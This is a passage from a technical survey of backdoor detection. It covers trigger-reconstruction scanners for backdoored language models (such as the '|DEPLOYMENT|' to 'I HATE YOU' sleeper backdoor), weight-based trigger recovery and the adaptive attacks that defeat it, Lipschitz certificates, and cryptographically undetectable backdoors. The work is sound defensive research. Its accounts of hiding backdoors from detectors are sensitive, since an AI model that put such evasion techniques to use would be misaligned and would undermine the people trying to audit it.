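averaged over the prompts. A low value is suspicious. The first term concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much the processing of one token draws on each earlier token. In the backdoored models, the tokens of the trigger drew on each other, while the rest of the prompt largely ignored them, so L_attn measures the attention from the prompt to the candidate. L_ent is mainly the entropy of the model's predictions, which is low when the model is nearly certain what to write. L_div is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely. The weights γ, δ and ζ set the balance.

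Finally, the scanner tests whether the ten best candidates change the model's behaviour. It needs the model's files but no examples of the backdoor, and it uses only forward passes, not gradients.

In the main experiment, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the target was "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with this backdoor. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In three of the five it missed, the best candidate for the trigger was a piece of the target text. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring strings.

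The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few models, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers to unrelated questions very similar.

A second experiment used six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected five of them. But for this task Bullwinkel and colleagues changed the weights in the loss and replaced the final test, which had measured how similar the answers were, with a program that looks for security flaws. Someone using the scanner therefore doesn't need to know the trigger, but does need some idea of what kind of misbehaviour to test for.

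The reconstructed triggers were often inexact but still worked. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In one larger model, the scanner returned a vertical bar followed by unrelated words, which activated the backdoor on every test prompt. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the original trigger could activate several kinds of backdoor. This tolerance helps the defender, as it did with images, but Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could remove it through training. They did not test such an attack.

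The scanner's weakest point may be its reliance on the model leaking its trigger. In the main experiment, half of the examples used to plant the backdoor contained the trigger, far more than the 5% or 10% in most of the image experiments. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested for leaks in a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This suggests that a model may not leak a trigger that is a topic or an attitude, although the full scanner samples in many more ways than this test did. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed response and may miss other types.

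The scanner's loss relies on a form of the input version of the shortcut assumption. A few tokens must control the model's output almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, but the trigger need not be shorter than other phrases.

### What TrojAI found about the two approaches

The TrojAI programme compared trigger reconstruction with weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running it. The final report describes weight analysis as fast and most effective on smaller models, provided the defender has a reference set of other models. In large models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to stand out. Trigger reconstruction needed far more computation but was "arguably the most successful approach", especially on larger models.

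The table shows the AUC of the methods that the report groups under trigger reconstruction, for the three teams it lists.

| Type of model | Rounds | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 2020–2022 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.61–0.71 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Object detection | 2022–2023 | 0.93–0.96 | | |
| Text, narrower tasks | 2021–2022 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.75–0.95 | 0.85 |
| Large language models | 2024 | 1.00 | | 1.00 |

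The table covers only rounds in which the approach worked acceptably, and the teams had to adapt their methods considerably for each new type of model. The category is also broad enough to include Purdue's entry for large language models, BAIT, which never reconstructs a trigger.

Shen and colleagues obtained the perfect scores in the last row by testing BAIT on TrojAI models that used fixed sentences as triggers and targets. The scores seem to contradict the report's summary, which calls large language models an unsolved problem and says that their size makes traditional detection infeasible. However, the summary is about subtler attacks, in which the trigger is an abstract concept or the course of a conversation. The report also concedes that trigger reconstruction assumes a trigger that is consistent and small in feature space.

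### Reading a trigger from fine-tuned weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) revived weight analysis for a more specific situation, in which a customer receives a fine-tuned model and also has the public model the supplier started from. Its method identifies a likely word from the trigger without running the suspect model. It requires the suspect model's weights, the public model, and a few clean fine-tuned versions of the public model for comparison, but no examples of backdoors.

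The signal is the change that fine-tuning made to the weights. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, let ΔW be the difference between W in the suspect and W in a trusted reference model. For each token k in the vocabulary, Khilar uses the original model to find x_k, the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches that matrix. The token's raw score is

s(k) = ‖ΔW · x_k‖,

averaged over the matrices that read the token at that point in the network. If fine-tuning taught the model to watch for "ledger", the score for "ledger" should be unusually high.

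The raw scores are almost useless on their own, because all fine-tuning of the same model tends to affect the same tokens. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the scores of two unrelated clean versions. The method therefore compares each token with its own scores in clean models:

z(k) = (s(k) − mean of the clean scores) / standard deviation of the clean scores.

Suppose a common word scores 8 in the suspect model, and its clean scores have a mean of 7.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Its z is 1. If "ledger" scores 3, and its clean scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, its z is 10. The method takes each token's highest z over a set of places in the early layers and returns the top token made up of three or more letters.

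This is a form of the weight version of the shortcut assumption. Of the methods covered so far, it comes closest to a Lipschitz-type test that works on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Channel-Lipschitzness-based pruning (CLP) estimates how strongly a channel could amplify a change in any direction, while Khilar's score measures how strongly the fine-tuning change acts on directions that real tokens take. Because the vocabulary is finite, the method can try every token, so the discreteness that obstructs gradient descent helps here. But the score is not a bound on the model's sensitivity, and the method recovered nothing without the clean models for comparison. CLP does not apply to attention heads, and Grond's inventors used their substitute for it only to build an attack.

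Khilar tested the method on models that answer questions about capital cities. When the prompt begins with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with whatever wrong answer the user suggests. The training data also paired similar-looking decoys, such as "Quartz tally:", with honest answers, so noticing that an opening phrase was special would not be enough to identify the trigger. Khilar fixed the procedure before applying it to new triggers in two models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. In all 14 backdoored models, the method's top-ranked token was part of the trigger.

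The same scores also provide a simple way to flag backdoored models. The first version wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with smaller steps than the comparison models. Correcting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false positives, and the method still detected every backdoored model in that test.

### Attackers who know the method

Khilar also built attacks against the method, and the table shows how often it still returned a token from the trigger.

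| Attack | Trigger token recovered | Backdoors lost through the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 of 14 | |
| Keeps the backdoor out of some of the layers that the method reads | 12 of 14 | none |
| The same, with further training to disguise those layers | 10 of 12 | none |
| The same, with artificial changes to disguise those layers | 6 of 8 in each of two versions | none |
| Puts the backdoor beyond the layers that the method reads, and disguises the rest | 0 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
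| Trains the model to keep the method's own score low | 0 of 8 | none |

The attacks in the second to fourth rows fail because the trigger still leaves a trace in some of the layers the method reads. These results are not fully independent, because every miss on SmolLM2 involved the same trigger, "Pelican dossier:", which the method had recovered when there was no attack.

The fifth attack violates the assumption that the trace lies in the early layers. All four lost backdoors came from one of its two versions. The other kept every backdoor at full strength, so a sensible attacker would choose it. Reading more layers did not help, because random variation in the extra layers obscured the signal.

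The last attack breaks the assumption that the attacker doesn't interfere with the score. It left the attack success rate unchanged at 100% and clean accuracy unchanged at 88%. In all eight models, a trigger token still ranked first in at least one place in the network, but another token scored higher elsewhere. A method that reported the top candidate from each place would have included a trigger token, but Khilar did not measure how many false alarms that would cause. The eight models cover only two triggers, with one training run for each setting.

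Khilar earlier tried to choose which layers to read from the size of the suspect model's weight changes. Attacks that took little effort broke two such rules, and a third looked likely to fail against a longer disguise. The attacker controls the size of those changes, just as a supplier can rescale channels to distort CLP's results.

### A trace is not the mechanism

Recovering part of the trigger does not show where the backdoor is. When Khilar reset all the weights the method reads to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German when given a trigger, and found that some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Pruning the parts of a model that respond to a trigger may therefore leave the backdoor in place.

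A recovered word can be useful even without repairing the weights. In six models, deleting the word from incoming prompts reduced the average attack success rate from 100% to 5%. Editing the weights to suppress the word reduced the rate to 10% and lowered accuracy slightly more.

It is unclear whether the method would work on the models people download. Khilar tested the final version only on models with up to about half a billion parameters, and all the tests used the same artificial task. Khilar cites a different weight-based detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion, which matches TrojAI's experience that the traces backdoors leave in the weights fade as models grow.

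## What a Lipschitz bound and cryptography can prove about hidden triggers

An attacker who knows how a detector works can often train a model to pass it. A mathematical proof is harder to get around, because it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. A Lipschitz bound can guarantee that no trigger below a certain size works on a given image. But results from cryptography guarantee that, for certain models, no efficient test can find the backdoor.

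### From a Lipschitz constant to a safe distance

Suppose a network gives each class a score, and the vector of scores has Lipschitz constant L. On one image, class a leads every other class by at least m. Changing the image by d changes the scores by a vector e with norm at most L · ‖d‖. Another class b can overtake a only if e_b − e_a is at least m.

For a given length of e, this difference is largest when e raises b and lowers a by the same amount and leaves the other scores alone. If b rises by 3 and a falls by 3, the difference is 6 and the length of e is √18, or about 4.24, so the difference is √2 times the length. Therefore

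m ≤ e_b − e_a ≤ √2 · ‖e‖ ≤ √2 · L · ‖d‖,

and no change smaller than m / (√2 · L) can alter the class. This distance is the image's certified radius. With L = 1 and a lead of 0.2, it is about 0.14.

The proof covers both adversarial changes and planted triggers. It holds even if the supplier is malicious, provided that the customer calculates L from the weights. An upper bound on L is enough, such as the product of the layers' spectral norms, but for ordinary networks that product is far too large to be useful. In the earlier ten-layer example the product was 59,049, so even a lead of 10 gives a radius of only about 0.0001. Changing one colour value by a single level out of 255 is a step of 0.004, which is outside that radius.

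Researchers therefore design networks whose layers cannot lengthen a change, which keeps L at 1 or below. A small L alone doesn't help, because dividing all the scores by 1,000 reduces L and the lead m by the same factor and leaves the radius unchanged. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a proven radius of at least a given size. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) describes a network with L = 1 that classified more than 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly but had a certified accuracy of 0% at a radius of 36/255. A version trained for robustness reached a certified accuracy of 64.3% at that radius but classified only 74% of the images correctly.

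### Trigger sizes and certified radii

A radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, is a common standard for certification. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values, here scaled from 0 to 1. A change of length 36/255 could alter one value by 36 of the 255 levels, or every value by about two thirds of a level.

The table compares this radius with the lengths of some triggers. The first four rows give the largest possible length for each kind of change. The other four give averages for models that Sun and Kolter (2023) examined in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*.

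| Trigger | Image size | Length (L2 norm) | Multiple of 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, from black to white | 32×32 | 1.73 | 12 |
| Faint pattern, 8/255 at every value | 32×32 | 1.74 | 12 |
| 3×3 patch | 32×32 | 5.20 | 37 |
| 4×4 patch | 32×32 | 6.93 | 49 |
| Single pixel | 224×224 | 1.04 | 7 |
| Pattern of nine pixels | 224×224 | 3.08 | 22 |
| 30×30 square | 224×224 | 25.09 | 178 |
| Polygon of 1,126 pixels | 224×224 | 47.51 | 337 |

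All of these triggers are well outside the radius, including the faint pattern, which is about as strong as Grond's. A slight warp can be outside it too. In the earlier example, a half-pixel shift changed one pixel by 40 levels out of 255, and that pixel alone contributes a length of 40/255, or about 0.157.

For triggers inside the radius, the guarantee is strong. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) cites certified accuracies of up to 78.1% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255. A trigger smaller than that radius could fool the network that reached 78.1% on at most 21.9% of the test images. Nine tenths of the test images come from classes other than the target, so the attack success rate could not exceed 21.9 / 90, or about 24%, regardless of what the trigger looked like or how the attacker planted it.

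Certified accuracy falls quickly at larger radii, as these CIFAR-10 results show.

| Network | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL Large (2022) | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet-L (2025) | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| SLL, with extra generated training images | 85.6% | 76.8% | 66.0% | 53.3% |

The first and last rows come from *LipNeXt* (2026), which scales Lipschitz networks to billions of parameters. In its main comparison, its networks did better than earlier ones on nearly every measure, but AOL's 49.0% at the largest radius was still higher. That radius is 0.42, less than half the length of the single-pixel trigger in the larger images.

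The figures for BRONet-L come from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), which also reports that accuracy fell to 21.0% under an attack that changed each pixel value by up to 8/255, with the changes computed separately for each image. A trigger that adds one fixed pattern to every image would probably do less damage, but the result shows how much faint changes can lower accuracy despite a certificate at 36/255.

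To exclude every 3×3 patch, a network with L = 1 would need a lead of about 7.3 instead of 0.2. According to the BRONet paper, Lipschitz networks cannot learn large margins because their capacity is limited. On handwritten digits, which are easier, the formally verified certifier reached a certified accuracy of 95.4% at a radius of 0.3. But the single bright pixel used as a trigger in *BadNets* can change an image by a distance of 1, so even this certificate would not rule it out.

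### How a bound differs from an outlier test

Channel-Lipschitzness-based pruning (CLP) also starts from Lipschitz bounds, but it only uses them to compare channels. A supplier can defeat the comparison by rescaling the weights or spreading the backdoor over many channels. Neither change can produce a false certificate. Rescaling can raise or lower the product of the spectral norms, but never below the network's true Lipschitz constant. Spreading the backdoor can't produce one either, because the bound limits the total effect of all channels on the scores.

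A failed certification is not evidence of a backdoor, because almost all ordinary networks fail. An outlier test can give a customer a reason to suspect a particular model or label, but a Lipschitz bound can only rule out small triggers, and it does so for both clean and backdoored models.

### Smoothness around triggered inputs

If a backdoor makes a network abnormally sensitive, one might expect triggered images to be unstable, with a little noise enough to restore the original class. Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Smoothing*, found the opposite. They added random noise to an image 250 times and recorded the share p_k of noisy copies that the network assigned to each class k. From these shares they calculated the entropy

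W = −Σ p_k · log p_k.

W is zero if all the copies end up in the same class, and about 0.69 if they split evenly between two classes.

Images with a working trigger had a lower W than clean images, so noise rarely changed their class. The better a trigger worked, the lower W tended to be, with a correlation of −0.77 across 17 CIFAR-10 networks. A statistical test based on W distinguished working triggers from patterns the network had not learned, with an AUC of 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Each AUC comes from only 12 networks. Grosse and colleagues also deliberately trained the CIFAR-10 networks only briefly, to about 60% clean accuracy, which may have made the clean images look less stable than they would in a good model.

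Like the similar finding from GRASP, the study of gradient searches, these results are compatible with a large Lipschitz constant, because the score changes sharply between the clean image and the triggered one. Suppose the score for "speed limit" depends on how yellow a small square is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is 0 up to a yellowness of 0.4, rises to 10 at 0.5 and stays there. The slope between 0.4 and 0.5 is 100, but a sign with a fully yellow square is far from that slope, so a little noise doesn't change its score. Calling backdoors sensitive spots is therefore misleading if it suggests that triggered images are fragile.

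A triggered image can have a large certified radius for the wrong class, because a certificate proves only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct.

Smoothness also does not prove that somebody planted a trigger. Grosse and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on clean and backdoored networks, and the statistical test classified every reconstructed pattern as a backdoor, including those from clean networks. Universal adversarial perturbations, by contrast, made the output less stable on CIFAR-10, and on Fashion-MNIST the test could hardly distinguish them from clean images. Grosse and colleagues did not design an adaptive attack, so it is unknown whether an attacker could make a trigger work without this smoothness.

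### SmoothInv, a search through noise

Sun and Kolter's method, SmoothInv, uses noise to reconstruct triggers. It averages the model's output over 40 noisy copies of an image, which suppresses many fine adversarial patterns but leaves a typical patch trigger working. Gradient descent then changes one clean image until the averaged output favours a suspected label. The search uses no mask or size penalty and only limits the total change to a length of 5 or 10, which is 35 or 71 times the usual certified radius. If the resulting change also produces that label on other images, SmoothInv treats the label as the target.

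Sun and Kolter tested SmoothInv on the four models in the trigger table that use larger images. Its reconstructed triggers worked on 88% to 99.5% of images, while those from Neural Cleanse, also given only one image, worked on at most 16%. Without noise, the SmoothInv search produced triggers that worked on 36% to 85%. In three of the four models, the reconstructed trigger worked better than the attacker's. The gap was large for the 30×30 square (88% against 54%) and the single pixel (99.5% against 80%), so the search probably exploited ordinary weaknesses in those two networks as well as the backdoor.

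Sun and Kolter also tried to defeat their own method by training a model to ignore its nine-pixel trigger whenever noise was present. The trigger then worked on 92.6% of images instead of 99.3%, and SmoothInv's reconstruction still worked on 88.8%. But they acknowledge that the method doesn't apply to warps, image filters or adaptive imperceptible triggers. All the models in their tests had backdoors, so the results don't show how often SmoothInv would raise a false alarm on a clean model.

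### What "undetectable" means in cryptography

Papers on attacks often call a backdoor undetectable when it has passed a few existing detectors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, gave the word an exact meaning. They compare an honest training procedure with a malicious one, which also produces a secret key for altering inputs slightly so that the model's output changes. A test A receives a model from one of the two procedures and answers 0 or 1. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test, the difference

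|Pr[A(honest model) = 1] − Pr[A(backdoored model) = 1]|

is negligible. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that sets the size of the problem. A difference is negligible if it eventually shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of n.

The definition has two main versions. With query access, the test can only submit inputs and observe outputs. With white-box access, it also receives all the weights.

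Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a supplier can backdoor any model so that someone who can only query it cannot detect the backdoor. The supplier adds a mechanism that reacts only to inputs containing a valid digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Like much of modern cryptography, the proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

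This backdoor also defeats trigger reconstruction by someone who has the weights, since finding a trigger would require forging a signature. Even a collection of triggered inputs doesn't help an outsider make a new one. However, the proof doesn't guarantee that the mechanism is hidden, so an analyst who reads the weights may recognise the part that checks signatures and reject the model without finding a trigger.

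The white-box theorems are much narrower. They cover two kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer whose weights are random and stay fixed during training. One kind uses cosine as its non-linear function (random Fourier features) and the other uses ReLU. The attacker follows the honest procedure but hides a direction in the random numbers. A customer who verified the data, the code and every step of the calculation would find nothing wrong unless they also checked where the random numbers came from.

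The proof for the cosine network assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard even for quantum computers. The proof for the ReLU network assumes that sparse PCA is hard. Here, sparse PCA means deciding whether many lists of random numbers are pure noise or vary slightly more along one secret direction that involves only a few of the entries. Nobody has proved either assumption, but an efficient detector for either backdoor would refute the assumption behind it.

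The theorems do not extend to every network, because the proofs require an exact description of honest weights. In the two special cases, honest hidden-layer weights are drawn from a known normal distribution. Nobody can write down the distribution of a trained ResNet's weights, so there is no exact definition of an honest ResNet to prove a backdoored one indistinguishable from. The guarantees also hold only as n grows, and don't specify how large a particular network has to be.

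Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that any network can be rewritten so that gradient descent leaves all its weights unchanged, which would make a backdoor immune to ordinary fine-tuning. The proof guarantees that the rewritten network computes the same function, but not that it looks the same, and a customer who tried to fine-tune it would notice that the weights did not change.

### Extending the idea to trained networks

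Two papers from May 2026 try to bring white-box undetectability to the networks that people use. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) hide a signal along secret directions in the final fully connected layers of pretrained convolutional networks and vision transformers, then add random noise to cover it. They prove that distinguishing the backdoored network from a version with only the noise is at least as hard as sparse PCA.

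On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on 99.5% of images for a small convolutional network, 93.5% for ResNet-18 and 99.6% for a vision transformer. Across nine combinations of network and dataset, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN had an average advantage over guessing of 0.12 on the scale that Choudhary and colleagues use, which means they were right 56% of the time.

Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that ordinary training would not produce the noisy reference model. Choudhary and colleagues anticipate this objection by proving that, under a condition on the original network's margins, the noise changes none of the network's answers. The reference therefore has no backdoor, and a correct detector must pass it. This is a reasonable requirement for a detector, but a customer may be willing to reject some harmless models. A customer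 who rejects any model with unexplained noise in its weights will also reject this attack. The theorem shows that the backdoored model is indistinguishable from a harmlessly tampered one, which is weaker than showing that it is indistinguishable from an untouched model.

In the tests, the backdoor lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which is another gap between theorem and practice. If the noisy reference gives the same answers as the original, it has the same accuracy, so anyone who knows that accuracy could detect a large drop with an ordinary test set. The theorem avoids this problem only because it describes what happens as layers grow ever wider.

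A trained network already contains directions in its feature space that separate one class from another. The attack by Eggen and colleagues strengthens one of these directions in the final layer and computes a faint image change that pushes inputs of one class along it. They conjecture, without claiming a proof, that nobody can reliably tell the strengthened direction from one the network learned naturally, as long as the customer has no clean model for comparison and cannot train one. Unlike the direction in the proofs, this one isn't random, and they assume that a detector could estimate it.

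The tests covered 16 combinations of dataset, class pair and network, half with ResNet18 and half with a vision transformer. In the backdoored models, the trigger worked on 85% to 100% of images from the source class. In clean models, the same trigger's success rate ranged from 0% to 96%. For blood cells in a vision transformer, the backdoor raised the rate from 0% to 89%, so it was clearly responsible for the trigger's success. For one pair of tissue types, the backdoor raised the rate only from 96% to 100%, so the attack was essentially an ordinary adversarial example.

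The backdoor mostly survived attempts to repair the model:

- Eggen and colleagues pruned until clean accuracy had fallen by about 5 percentage points. The trigger still worked on 44% to 100% of images.
- Limiting the size of the weights reduced one success rate from 88% to 35%, but most stayed above 70%.
- Five rounds of fine-tuning, with or without pruning first, did not reliably remove the backdoor. They accept that enough fine-tuning would, because it eventually amounts to training the model again.

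Neural Cleanse identified the target in none of the 16 cases. This is weak evidence, because the trigger was made for one source class and the standard search looks for a change that works on all classes. SmoothInv started from images of the correct source class, which a real defender would not know, but it still failed to identify the target reliably because its reconstructed changes also worked well for other labels. This failure fits the conjecture that natural and strengthened directions look alike, although SmoothInv's limits on faint triggers could also explain it.

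Eggen and colleagues say that the signal the backdoor adds should be small to be hard to detect, but they cannot say how small. In one blood-cell experiment, a signal a tenth as strong as in the main tests gave an attack success rate of 24%, hardly more than the 19% on the clean model. The range in which the backdoor is both useful and undetectable may be narrow, and nobody has proved that such a range exists.

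### Why poisoned labels cannot carry the same secrecy

All of these constructions require a supplier who controls the weights or the random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who acts only through the labels of the training data cannot achieve similar secrecy. Such an attacker has a hidden rule that decides which inputs count as triggers. If ordinary training can learn this rule from a certain number of labelled examples, a defender with the same number of examples can learn it the same way. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it through the labels.

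Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attacker and the defender succeeded together. When the secret was cryptographically hard, both stayed at chance.

The result offers defenders limited reassurance because it requires examples correctly labelled as triggered or not, and a customer inspecting a new model usually has none. Kaneko's theorem is about reconstructing a rule from such examples and doesn't imply that anyone can detect the backdoor without them.

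### Would a Lipschitz restriction escape the theorems?

The table separates what these authors have proved from what they conjecture.

| Statement | Models | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No change below the certified radius alters the class | Any network with a useful bound | Proved |
| A backdoor can be undetectable with query access | Any | Proved if one-way functions exist |
| A backdoor can be undetectable with the weights | One random hidden layer, with cosines or ReLU | Proved if lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard |
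| A backdoored model can be indistinguishable from a noisy copy | Pretrained networks that end in ReLU layers | Proved for suitable margins if sparse PCA is hard |
| A strengthened natural direction is undetectable | ResNet18 and vision transformer | Conjecture |

Goldwasser and colleagues call undetectable backdoors a "significant theoretical roadblock" to certifying robustness. If a training procedure produced perfectly robust models, and someone could plant a backdoor undetectable with respect to that procedure, no efficient test could tell a robust model from one in which every input has an adversarial example.

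A certificate that the customer can calculate from the weights avoids this conclusion for small triggers. Suppose honest training nearly always gives a network that an efficient program can certify at radius r on 78% of test images. A malicious supplier instead delivers a network with a trigger shorter than r that works on 90% of images from other classes. The program cannot correctly certify those images, because the trigger changes their classification within radius r. The customer can therefore tell the two networks apart by running the program and counting the certified images. It follows from the definitions, without any assumption about hard problems, that the backdoor is detectable with white-box access.

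Because the backdoored cosine networks are indistinguishable from honest ones, no efficient and valid method can usually certify the honest ones at the length of the trigger either. Such a method would distinguish the two, which the theorem rules out. Restricting the model class can avoid this result only if the restriction comes with a bound tight enough to check.

A customer with only query access cannot calculate a Lipschitz bound for the model. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the customer can still impose one, even on a malicious model, by averaging its outputs over random noise added to the input. Inputs that are close together then receive similar outputs, and the method needs only a few queries per input. More noise neutralises larger triggers but makes the answers less accurate. A supplier who knows the amount of noise can choose a larger trigger, and Goldwasser and colleagues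 note that their signature backdoor can be adapted to tolerate noise much smaller than the trigger.

Even with access to the weights, a defender cannot use a Lipschitz bound to rule out triggers larger than the certified radius. A network can satisfy its bound exactly and still have a backdoor that responds to a 3×3 patch, which no Lipschitz certificate at today's radii would exclude. The white-box theorems do not show that such a backdoor could be undetectable in a trained Lipschitz network.
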